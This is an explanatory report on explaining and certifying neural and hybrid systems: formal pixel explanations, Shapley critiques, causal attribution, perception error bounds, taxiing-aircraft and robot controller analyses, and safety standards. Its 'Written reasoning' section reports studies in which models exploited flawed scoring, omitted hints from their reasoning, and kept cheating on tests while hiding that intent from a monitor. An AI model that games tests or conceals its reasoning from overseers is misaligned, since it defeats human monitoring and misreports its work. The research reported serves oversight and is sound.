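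The resulting set is irreducible but not necessarily the smallest possible. For general networks, finding the smallest set is intractable, according to *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026). Finding even an irreducible set takes many verification queries, so *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) uses linear bounds to discard many pixels at once. The table compares FAME with VERIX+, the best earlier tool, by average explanation size and time.

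| Network | VERIX+ | FAME |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, fully connected | 280 pixels, 14 seconds | 225 pixels, 9 seconds |
| Handwritten digits, convolutional | 160 pixels, 57 seconds | 122 pixels, 6 seconds |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313 pixels, 56 seconds | 333 pixels, 5 seconds |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338 pixels, 185 seconds | 322 pixels, 7 seconds |

FAME's sets may still contain a few unnecessary pixels because its bounds are loose. Boumazouza and colleagues also produced what they believe are the first formal explanations for a ResNet, a deeper kind of image network. Their ResNet classifies tiny photographs and is much smaller than a car's detector.

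The guarantee is also narrower than in the braking example. It holds only if the other pixels change by no more than 5% of the brightness range for digits and 1% for traffic signs. An engineer learns which pixels must stay fixed to keep the answer the same when the others change slightly, but a few hundred scattered pixels may not help her understand why the network recognised a stop sign.

### The weight of each piece of evidence

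A Bayesian model can show how much each observation contributed to a conclusion. In the earlier example, someone is at the crossing on 1% of approaches, and an alarm is 49.5 times as likely when a person is there as when nobody is. Logarithms turn the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition. In decibans, a unit that Alan Turing and his fellow codebreakers used, a factor of ten counts as 10:

| Evidence | Contribution in decibans | Running total | Probability of a person |
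|---|---|---|---|
| How often people are there | −20 | −20 | 1% |
| Alarm from the camera's detector | +17 | −3 | 33% |
| Radar echo, ten times as likely with a person there | +10 | +7 | 83% |

An engineer who doubts the conclusion can see which number to dispute. If the sensors' errors are not independent, for instance because heavy rain can trigger both sensors, the radar echo adds less than 10. The calculation takes the camera's alarm as given, so it does not explain what in the image triggered the alarm.

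### Which event caused the stop

An investigator usually wants to know what caused an event. The simplest test, the "but-for" test, is whether the event would have happened without the suspected cause. Suppose a car's neural controller braked, but a guard would have braked moments later if the controller had not. The car would have stopped either way, so by this test the controller's command did not cause the stop.

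Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of actual causation that handles such cases. In its later form, it has three conditions:

1. The supposed cause and the outcome both happened.
2. There are some other facts such that, if we hold them as they actually were and change the supposed cause, the outcome no longer happens.
3. No smaller part of the supposed cause passes the same test.

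If we hold fixed that the guard did not brake and remove the controller's command, the car drives on, so the command was a cause. The but-for test has a similar weakness in formal models of argument. *Beyond But-for Test* (2026) shows that it may yield no explanation beyond the conclusion itself.

ReX, a tool from Hana Chockler and colleagues, applies a version of this definition to image classifiers. It uses a neutral colour to cover different combinations of regions in an image and runs the classifier on each result. A region is a cause of the label "person" if the label stays the same when some other regions are covered but changes when this region is covered too. If at least k other regions have to be covered first, the region's responsibility is 1/(1 + k). For example, if the head alone or the legs alone is enough for the label, each has a responsibility of one half. ReX divides the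 most responsible regions further, then uncovers pixels in order of responsibility until the classifier gives the original label again.

Since ReX only needs to run the classifier, it works on networks far too large for formal explanations. But it tests only a sample of combinations, and partly covered images may be unlike anything in the training data. The result also depends on the colour used to cover parts of the image.

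### Scores for a network's inputs

Feature attribution scores each input by how much it contributed to the output. The best-known tool, SHAP, estimates Shapley values, which come from a game theory method for dividing a team's winnings among its members.

Suppose an engineer learns the three facts about the night-time stop in random order. If all combinations of facts are equally likely, she initially expects the car to brake half the time. Each new fact may change that expectation, and a fact's Shapley value is its average effect on her expectation over all possible orders. The values add up to the actual output minus the average output (*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, 2026). Here the sum is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

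Learning that it is night raises her expectation by 0.25 if she knows only the radar report and lowers it by 0.25 if she knows only the camera report. In every other case it has no effect. The two changes cancel, so "night" has a Shapley value of 0, even though it belongs to one of the two formal explanations. Huang and Marques-Silva use a rule of this form as one of their counterexamples.

The opposite error also occurs. Suppose a fault monitor raises an alarm if it is switched on and exactly one of three sensors reports nobody. The monitor is on, all three sensors report a person, and there is no alarm. The sensor reports alone guarantee that there is no alarm, so the switch is irrelevant, meaning that it belongs to no formal explanation. Yet the switch has the largest Shapley value in absolute terms, at 0.17, compared with −0.12 for each sensor. Huang and Marques-Silva proved that such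 functions exist for any number of inputs from four upwards. The problem also arises in two published decision trees, one of them for diagnosing meningitis. An irrelevant input outranks a relevant one in 20% of possible cases for one tree and 17% for the other.

One reply is that Shapley values measure something different. When an engineer knows nothing about the sensors, learning that the monitor is on does make an alarm more likely, and the score of 0.17 reflects that. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) adds that there are several kinds of Shapley value, including one that measures the effect of setting an input and one that measures the effect of observing it. These two agree only when the inputs are independent. Huang and Marques-Silva object that earlier work promised a score of 0 for inputs with no influence, and that people read the scores as measures of importance. Their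 proof is a strong reason not to use SHAP to rule out a possible cause of a failure, but a weaker objection to using it to summarize how the output varies on average.

Another reply keeps Shapley's formula but changes the value function. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give a set of facts the value 1 if it guarantees the output and 0 otherwise. An input then scores 0 if and only if it is irrelevant.

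| Fact about the stop | Formal explanations that include it | Usual Shapley value | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The radar reports a person | Both | 0.375 | 0.667 |
| The camera reports a person | One | 0.125 | 0.167 |
| It is night | One | 0 | 0.167 |

Létoffé and colleagues compared the two methods' rankings on 11 datasets, using a measure of overlap from 0 to 1 that gives more weight to the top few inputs. The average overlap ranged from 0.84 for a small decision tree to 0 for a network that reads handwritten digits. This shows that the choice of method matters most for complex models, but the corrected ranking may not be right for the digit network, because the program checked its guarantees there only against a sample of inputs.

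That compromise is hard to avoid because deciding whether an input is relevant is NP-hard even for very simple classifiers (*Shapley Revisited*, 2025). Any score that is zero exactly for the irrelevant inputs is therefore also hard to compute.

SHAP can also misrank causes when one event blocks another. In an example from *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026), a failed check kept Alice's bad credit record from affecting a decision on her loan, but her gender did affect it. SHAP still gave her credit a higher score (0.174) than her gender (0.107). The paper's framework ranked them correctly by holding the failed check fixed, much as the investigator did with the guard's inaction.

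A more general limit applies to explanations of single decisions. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it narrows down which functions the model might be computing. They proved that several popular kinds of explanation, including SHAP scores and counterfactuals, fail this test for complex models without further assumptions. Without such assumptions, an assessor cannot infer how a detector will behave elsewhere from its SHAP scores on a few images.

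### Where a hybrid's trace ends

In a hybrid system that keeps its rules explicit, people can trace a decision back to the symbols behind it. For the car, the trace might read "person on the crossing, distance below the stopping distance, therefore brake". Marra and colleagues say that such a trace is faithful to the symbolic computation but does not explain how the network produced its symbols. If the network has learned a reasoning shortcut, the trace records the wrong symbols just as it would record correct ones. If engineers use the rules only as a penalty during training, the system produces no such trace.

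The trace still helps an investigator. If the decision was wrong but the symbols were right, she can look for the fault in the rules. If a symbol was wrong, she has to study the network. Marra and colleagues suggest looking for the circuits in it that carry out a computation, or training a replacement model that is easier to analyse.

Anthropic used both ideas in a 2025 study of its language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers traced how the model added 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the approximate size of the sum, another worked out the last digit, and together they produced 95. When asked how it had found the answer, the model instead described the school method of carrying the one. The researchers could test their own account by altering parts of the network and observing the effect, but they gained satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they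 tried. An engineer can use such findings to locate a fault, but they do not provide the complete understanding an assessor needs.

### Written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning often omits what influenced the answer. Another group at Anthropic tested this in 2025 by asking models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time.

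Models trained on tasks with a flaw in the scoring learned to exploit it in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six tasks the flaw appeared in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

Written reasoning can still expose misconduct. In a 2025 experiment at OpenAI, a monitoring model that could read a coding model's reasoning caught 95% of the coding model's attempts to cheat on tests, while a monitor that saw only its actions caught 60%. When the researchers penalised reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, the coding model often went on cheating without writing about it. An admission in the reasoning is therefore good evidence of a problem, but reasoning that contains no admission is only weak evidence that the model is safe.

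### Whether explanations help people

Even a faithful explanation may not improve its reader's decisions. *Neuro-Symbolic methods for Trustworthy AI* (Michel–Delétie and Sarker, 2024) reviews earlier research and reports that explanations can help novices work with AI but do not necessarily help experts. It also cites evidence that explanations can make joint decisions quicker but less accurate, and can lead people to rely on AI too much.

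Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a randomised study published in the medical journal JAMA in 2023. They asked 457 hospital clinicians in the United States to diagnose the causes of acute respiratory failure in written cases. The clinicians saw predictions from an ordinary AI model in some cases and from a deliberately biased one in others. One biased model predicted pneumonia for every patient aged 80 or over. About half the clinicians also saw an image of the areas of the chest X-ray that had influenced the prediction. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time.

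| AI model | Change in accuracy, prediction only | Change in accuracy, with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +2.9 percentage points | +4.4 percentage points |
| Biased | −11.3 percentage points | −9.1 percentage points |

The explanations did not reliably protect the clinicians from the biased models, since the difference of about two points could be due to chance. But the clinicians worked on written cases and might be more careful with real patients.

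Showing people the whole model can even make its mistakes harder to notice. In experiments with 3,800 participants, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple formula. Participants who could see how the formula weighted each feature were worse at correcting it when it was badly wrong about an unusual apartment than those who saw only its prediction, apparently because they had too much information to take in. Drawing their attention to the unusual features reduced the problem.

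Explanations work better when checking them takes less effort than doing the task. Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Explanations reduced over-reliance on the AI when the maze was hard and the explanation made a wrong answer easy to spot. The tool that helped people review cloud access policies fits this pattern, because reading a list of permitted requests is easier than working it out from the policy. An investigator has time to check a derivation against the car's records, but a safety driver with three seconds left can look at the road more quickly than she can check an explanation.

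## From separate guarantees to a certified system

An assessor has more time than a safety driver, but she gets her evidence in separate pieces. For the car at the crossing, she might have a proof about the braking program, a calibrated bound on the error in the measured distance, and a record of brake tests. Each applies only under its own conditions, but she needs a claim about the whole car.

### Contracts between components

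Engineers can join such pieces with contracts, an approach called assume-guarantee reasoning. A contract states what a component assumes about its inputs and surroundings, and what it guarantees as long as those assumptions hold. Engineers check each component against its contract, then check that every assumption follows from another component's guarantee or from the operating conditions.

| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
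|---|---|---|
| Distance estimate | The approach resembles those recorded for calibration | On at least 99% of approaches, the estimate stays within 2 metres of the true distance throughout |
| Brakes | The road is dry and level | The brakes take effect within 0.5 seconds and slow the car by at least 5 m/s² |
| Braking program | The two guarantees above hold, and the car travels at 10 m/s or less | The car stops before an occupied crossing |

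The contracts fit together in four steps:

1. At 10 m/s, the car needs 15 metres to stop.
2. If the estimate is 17 metres and the error is at most 2 metres, the true distance is at least 15 metres. The program therefore brakes as soon as the estimate falls to 17 metres.
3. On every approach where the error stays within 2 metres, the earlier stopping-distance proof applies and the car stops in time.
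4. The error stays within 2 metres on at least 99% of approaches, so the car stops in time on at least 99% of approaches like those calibrated.

The margin can make the car brake earlier than necessary. When the estimate is 2 metres too short, the car starts braking 19 metres from the crossing instead of 15.

Other failures add to the 1%. Suppose that the detector misses the person altogether on one approach in 1,000, and that brake tests support a claim of at most one weak stop in 10,000. The chance that at least one of the three things goes wrong is at most the sum of their probabilities:

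1% + 0.1% + 0.01% = 1.11%

This sum is valid even if the failures are correlated. Engineers can also use it to decide where to work, since better brakes would hardly change the total. But it mixes a statistical bound with test results and relies on a proof about a model of the car. Zheng and colleagues warn against reducing such different kinds of evidence to one confidence score, so the assessor should keep the list of assumptions beside the 1.11%.

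### A bound for the whole approach

The 99% in the contract applies to whole approaches. Suppose the engineers had calibrated single frames instead, so that the error is within 2 metres in 99% of frames, and the camera takes 100 frames on the way to the crossing. Every approach might then contain exactly one bad frame, in which case the bound would fail on every approach even though the claim about frames was true. If the errors were independent, the bound would hold throughout on 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of approaches. If all the bad frames fell in 1% of approaches, it would hold on the other 99%. The single-frame figure is compatible with all these cases, so it provides no guarantee for a whole approach.

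One fix is to require a higher confidence level for each frame. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, explain that keeping the overall error rate over T frames to α requires a confidence level of 1 − α/T for each frame. For the car, this is 99.99% per frame, which requires at least 9,999 recorded approaches and usually gives a much wider bound.

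Engineers can use less data by reducing each recorded approach to its largest error and applying conformal prediction to those errors. They then need at least 99 approaches, and the errors within an approach can be correlated in any way. The resulting 99% is an average over all the calibration sets they might have collected. With only 99 approaches, there is a 37% chance that the true rate for their particular set is below 99%. With 1,000, the rate is almost certainly above 98%.

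A single bound for the whole approach also has to cover the part where errors are largest. Perception errors often depend on the machine's situation, for example when images blur at high speed. In *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025) therefore divide the possible states into regions and calibrate a separate bound for each. Suppose that errors of 2 metres occur only when the crossing is more than 25 metres away, and that the error stays within 1 metre at shorter distances. With two regions, each bound needs 99.5% confidence to give 99% overall. If the 1-metre bound holds at that level, the car can wait to brake until the estimated distance is 16 metres.

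Most machines have no short formula for a safe stopping distance. For these, Waite and colleagues use reachability analysis, in which software calculates every state the machine could reach if the errors stay within their bounds, and checks that none is unsafe. They proved that if the bounds hold over a whole run with probability at least 1 − α, the machine stays inside the calculated states with at least that probability. Using more regions lets the bounds fit the errors more closely, but each region's bound then needs a higher confidence. A search program looks for a division into regions that keeps the calculated set of states small.

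Geng and colleagues extended the method and tested it on a simulated car that climbs a hill using camera images, and on a tenth-scale racing car with lidar. In both cases, the sets of reachable states were significantly smaller than with bounds that vary only over time. When the car's position is uncertain, it might be in either of two driving modes, and their software has to follow both. These branches multiply, so the software merges those that overlap, which loses some precision but lets it finish.

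### An aircraft that taxis by camera

A bound limits the size of an error but leaves out how often each kind of error occurs. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, used those frequencies to analyse an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. A 24-layer network called TaxiNet looks at a camera image and estimates the aircraft's distance from the line and its heading. The researchers replaced the camera and the network with a table of measured error rates:

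1. They divided the aircraft's position into five bands and its heading into three: left, straight and right.
2. They ran TaxiNet on 11,108 labelled images and counted its answers. When the aircraft was pointing straight, TaxiNet reported "straight" 67.5% of the time, "left" 30.4% and "right" 2.1%.
3. They joined these rates to simple models of the controller and the aircraft's movement. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current one.
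4. PRISM, a program that analyses such models, calculated the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway, or turns more than 35 degrees away from the line, within a given number of steps.

One route to failure takes two steps. In this model, an aircraft on the line and pointing straight receives a command to turn right 27% of the time, mostly because TaxiNet misclassifies its heading as left. The aircraft is then to the right of the line and pointing right. From there, the errors make the controller turn it right again 3.7% of the time, which takes it past 35 degrees. The two steps have a combined probability of about 1%. PRISM adds up the probabilities of all such routes, which took less than 0.1 seconds for 30 steps. The size of the calculation depends on the number of bands, not the size of the network.

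The researchers also extracted rules describing which of TaxiNet's internal values had accompanied large errors, and used these rules as a guard, which rejected 17.9% of the images. On the remaining images, TaxiNet got the heading right 76% of the time instead of 70%, and the position 66% instead of 62%. After a rejection, the system takes another picture, and it gives up after ten rejections in a row. The guard lowered the calculated probability of an accident. But the model's figure for the chance of ten rejections in a row, 0.179¹⁰ or about one in 30 million, is right only if the rejections are independent.

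The error rates are estimates as well. TaxiNet did not place the aircraft on the right in any of the 398 images taken far to the left of the line, but the true rate of that mistake could still be as high as 0.75%. Păsăreanu and colleagues tried a tool that carries this uncertainty through to the final answer. It could not get beyond four steps within two hours, even after they left out every kind of error that never occurred in the data.

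Their analysis assumed that the images in use resemble the test images. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) examined the effect of changing light by splitting TaxiNet's test images into bright and dark ones and making a separate error table for each. TaxiNet got the heading right in 91% of the bright images and 54% of the dark ones. The table below gives the highest probability that the aircraft strays too far within 40 steps, given at least a 90% probability that it starts on the line and pointing straight.

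| Light | Probability of straying too far |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark throughout | 55.1% |
| All images pooled in one error table | 30.7% |

The pooled figure is about ten times too high for bright light and far too low for darkness. An assessor who saw only this figure might reject a system that is much safer by day, or approve one for night use on a far too optimistic estimate.

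Watson and colleagues also showed how to join stretches of taxiing when nobody knows how the light will change. Suppose each stretch has an error probability of at most ε whenever the aircraft starts in a good enough position, and otherwise leaves it in a good enough position for the next stretch. Then k stretches, in any order of bright and dark, have an error probability of at most

1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ

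If ε is 1%, the limit for ten stretches is 9.6%. This is a contract applied over time, in which each stretch guarantees the starting position that the next one assumes.

### A controller designed around the errors

Boeing's controller already existed when the researchers analysed it. In *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components*, Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues (2024) instead used software to design a controller suited to the network's measured errors. They call the method DeepDECS.

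In the main example, a robot travels between waypoints and may meet another moving machine. At each waypoint, a network predicts whether the two are on a collision course, and the robot either goes on or waits. The robot must have at least a 90% chance of completing its journey without a collision, and should also be quick. In the model, another machine is nearby 80% of the time and on a collision course in a quarter of those cases, so a robot that never waited would collide 20% of the time.

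DeepDECS also runs a check on each prediction. One such check passes a prediction only if the network's calibrated confidence is at least 0.8. Passing does not prove that the prediction is right, but it changes how much the controller should rely on it. Bayes' rule, applied to the researchers' counts from 49,000 test cases and their one-in-four rate of collision courses, gives these probabilities:

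| Network's prediction | Check | Chance of a collision course |
|---|---|---|
| Collision course | Passed | 82% |
| Collision course | Failed | 46% |
| Clear | Failed | 10% |
| Clear | Passed | 2% |

A controller that ignored the check would have to treat both kinds of "clear" alike, although one is about five times as risky as the other. DeepDECS gives the robot a separate probability of waiting in each of the four cases. The researchers tried all 14,641 combinations of these probabilities from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and used PRISM to calculate the collision risk and journey time for each. Of the combinations that met the 90% requirement, they kept those with the best trade-offs between safety and speed.

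Calinescu and colleagues proved that adding another check never makes the best available controller worse. The software can ignore a check that gives random answers and do the opposite of what a consistently wrong one suggests. In their tests, the first check brought most of the improvement, and a second added much less. They also proved that no controller with imperfect perception can meet a requirement that is impossible with perfect perception, so engineers can rule out an unworkable design before training a network.

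Their other example was a system that warns inattentive drivers and has to limit both the risk and the nuisance of the warnings over a 45-minute trip. When the software designed controllers assuming the network was always right, none was expected to meet both limits, and their actual results differed from the expected ones. Controllers designed to account for the network's measured errors met both limits.

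This is good evidence for including the errors in the design, but the tests were simulated and the requirements were modest. A one-in-ten chance of collision is acceptable for this robot only because the researchers assumed its collisions are not catastrophic.

### What breaks the chain

The Markov chains in both studies draw the perception error independently at each step. When the aircraft points right, TaxiNet outputs "left" 10.7% of the time, so the Markov model assigns two such mistakes in a row a probability of 1.1%. A lasting cause, such as a shadow on the taxiway, could raise this to nearly 10.7%. A bound on the largest error in a whole run avoids this problem because it does not require errors at different steps to be independent.

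The system's guarantee does not hold in conditions that the calibration data don't cover. If the engineers recorded only daytime approaches, the braking proof is still correct at night, but there is no evidence for the 2 metres it assumes. Changing the controller can also invalidate the guarantee. Waite and colleagues require the recordings to come from the controller that the machine will use, because a car that corners faster or brakes later will record different scenes with its camera.

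Retraining the network invalidates the calibration, but contracts limit how much work must be redone. If the new network also keeps its error within 2 metres on 99% of approaches, the braking proof needs no change. If its bound is 2.5 metres, the engineers raise the braking point to 17.5 metres. They can test the new network on old recordings if nobody used those recordings to train it or to choose among candidate networks. *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025) describes a version of DeepDECS that designs a new controller from the updated network's error measurements while the system is in use. This keeps the controller matched to the network, but the new measurements still need representative data.

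Two components can also each meet their contracts and still interpret the data they exchange differently. The table shows how fast the car would be going at the crossing if the engineers overlooked one mismatch. The rows on timing and vocabulary assume that the estimate is also 2 metres too long.

| Mismatch | Example | Speed at the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Units | The estimate is in feet, and the braking program reads it as metres | 36 km/h |
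| Timing | The estimate is 0.3 seconds old when it arrives | 20 km/h |
| Vocabulary | "Distance" means distance from the camera, which is 2 metres behind the front bumper | 16 km/h |

To prevent this, Zheng and colleagues want each interface to specify units, coordinate systems, timing, the meaning of each object class, and how to express uncertainty. A perception component should also report where its answer came from and when that answer stops being valid. If an assumption fails, it should report "unknown" or "degraded" instead of passing on a guess.

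These interfaces are part of their Foundation Model Assurance Stack, a plan for systems that contain large general-purpose models. The models help describe the surroundings and draft specifications and tests, but never have unchecked control of the machine. Testing looks for failures and sets the thresholds at which a guard should intervene. Formal verification covers the contracts, the interfaces and every translation between them, such as the step from a detected shape to the statement "a person is on the crossing". A guard with a simple backup controller enforces the results while the machine runs. Zheng and colleagues present the stack as a research agenda and report no experiments with it, so the individual parts have more support than the full stack. They list combining evidence from different components as an open problem.

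### People, tools and upkeep

Calinescu and colleagues estimate that an engineer who knows the tools can model a small or medium-sized system in a few hours. Designing the robot's controllers took less than an hour on a laptop, and designing the driver-warning controllers took five hours on five processors. The checks added between 0.2 and 110 milliseconds to each prediction. That matters little for a driver warning, but the slowest checks would use up about a fifth of the car's half-second delay.

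Collecting data is likely to cost more. Suppose the car's engineers want 1,000 recorded approaches for each of 20 combinations of light, weather and road surface. A crew that records 50 a day would need 400 days, and each recording needs an independent measurement of the true distance. A new camera or mounting position could make the whole collection obsolete.

The work also requires people whose training rarely overlaps. A specialist in perception can judge whether the recordings are representative, a statistician whether the bound is valid, and a verification engineer whether the proof uses it correctly. Somebody has to be responsible for the contracts that connect their work. Zheng and colleagues recommend keeping contracts under version control and revising them along with the model, its training data and its operating conditions. XCON's maintainers faced a similar burden when half of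 its rules changed every year.

Contracts cannot reveal a hazard that nobody thought of. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a study that found previously unrecognised hazards in both a program for monitoring drug prescriptions and a face recognition system used in criminal justice. The study used System Theoretic Process Analysis, which examines a whole system, including the people and organisations around it. Such an analysis needs people who know how the pharmacy or police station works as well as people who know the software.

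### What certifiers require

Bloomfield and Rushby sort designs by how much "assurance credit" they take for the learned part, meaning how much the safety argument relies on it. The argument for the car in this example relies on the distance estimate being good enough on 99% of approaches. The argument for a drone needs no credit for its neural controller if a conventional guard keeps the drone inside a geofence. Engineers have long treated bought-in software of uncertain quality similarly, by surrounding it with parts they can trust. Current standards differ in how directly they support this approach.

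The clearest support for hybrid designs, in which conventional parts constrain learned ones, comes from ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI. It distinguishes AI that existing safety standards can cover, AI that needs additional measures, and AI for which no adequate measures are known. The measures it describes include a conventional function that keeps the AI within safe limits, a switch to a backup, and diverse redundancy. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is intended to turn this guidance into requirements. Both documents favour hybrid designs, as does ASTM F3269, the guideline for guarded functions in unmanned aircraft.

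For road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) extends the existing car safety standards to AI. Developers must derive safety requirements for the AI component, show that their data are suitable, and build an assurance argument that they maintain after release. Redundancy and monitoring can count as evidence, so the document allows hybrid designs without requiring them. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a complete safety case and an independent assessment of it, whatever technology the product uses.

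Aviation regulators have concentrated on the learned part. In November 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed its first detailed rules on AI trustworthiness, which cover systems that learn from data and that assist people or work alongside them. Developers must define the operating conditions, control the quality of the data and document how they trained and tested the model. EASA's roadmap leaves logic-based and hybrid AI for later, so the proposal largely omits them as a separate category. Drafts of ARP6983/ED-324, a joint text by the aviation standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE, focus on models that engineers train and freeze before use. A guard written as ordinary software would follow the established aviation process, while the network would follow the new one.

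None of these documents gives credit merely for combining methods. A developer who adds rules to a network still has to show what the rules guarantee and under which assumptions. UL 4600 also requires developers to track whether those assumptions hold in service, using measurements called safety performance indicators. For the car, one indicator could be how often the distance estimate is wrong by more than 2 metres. The car can calculate the error after each approach, because its wheel sensors measure how far it travelled between each image and the crossing. If the error exceeds 2 metres on clearly more than 1% of approaches, the contract has failed, even if nobody has been hurt.
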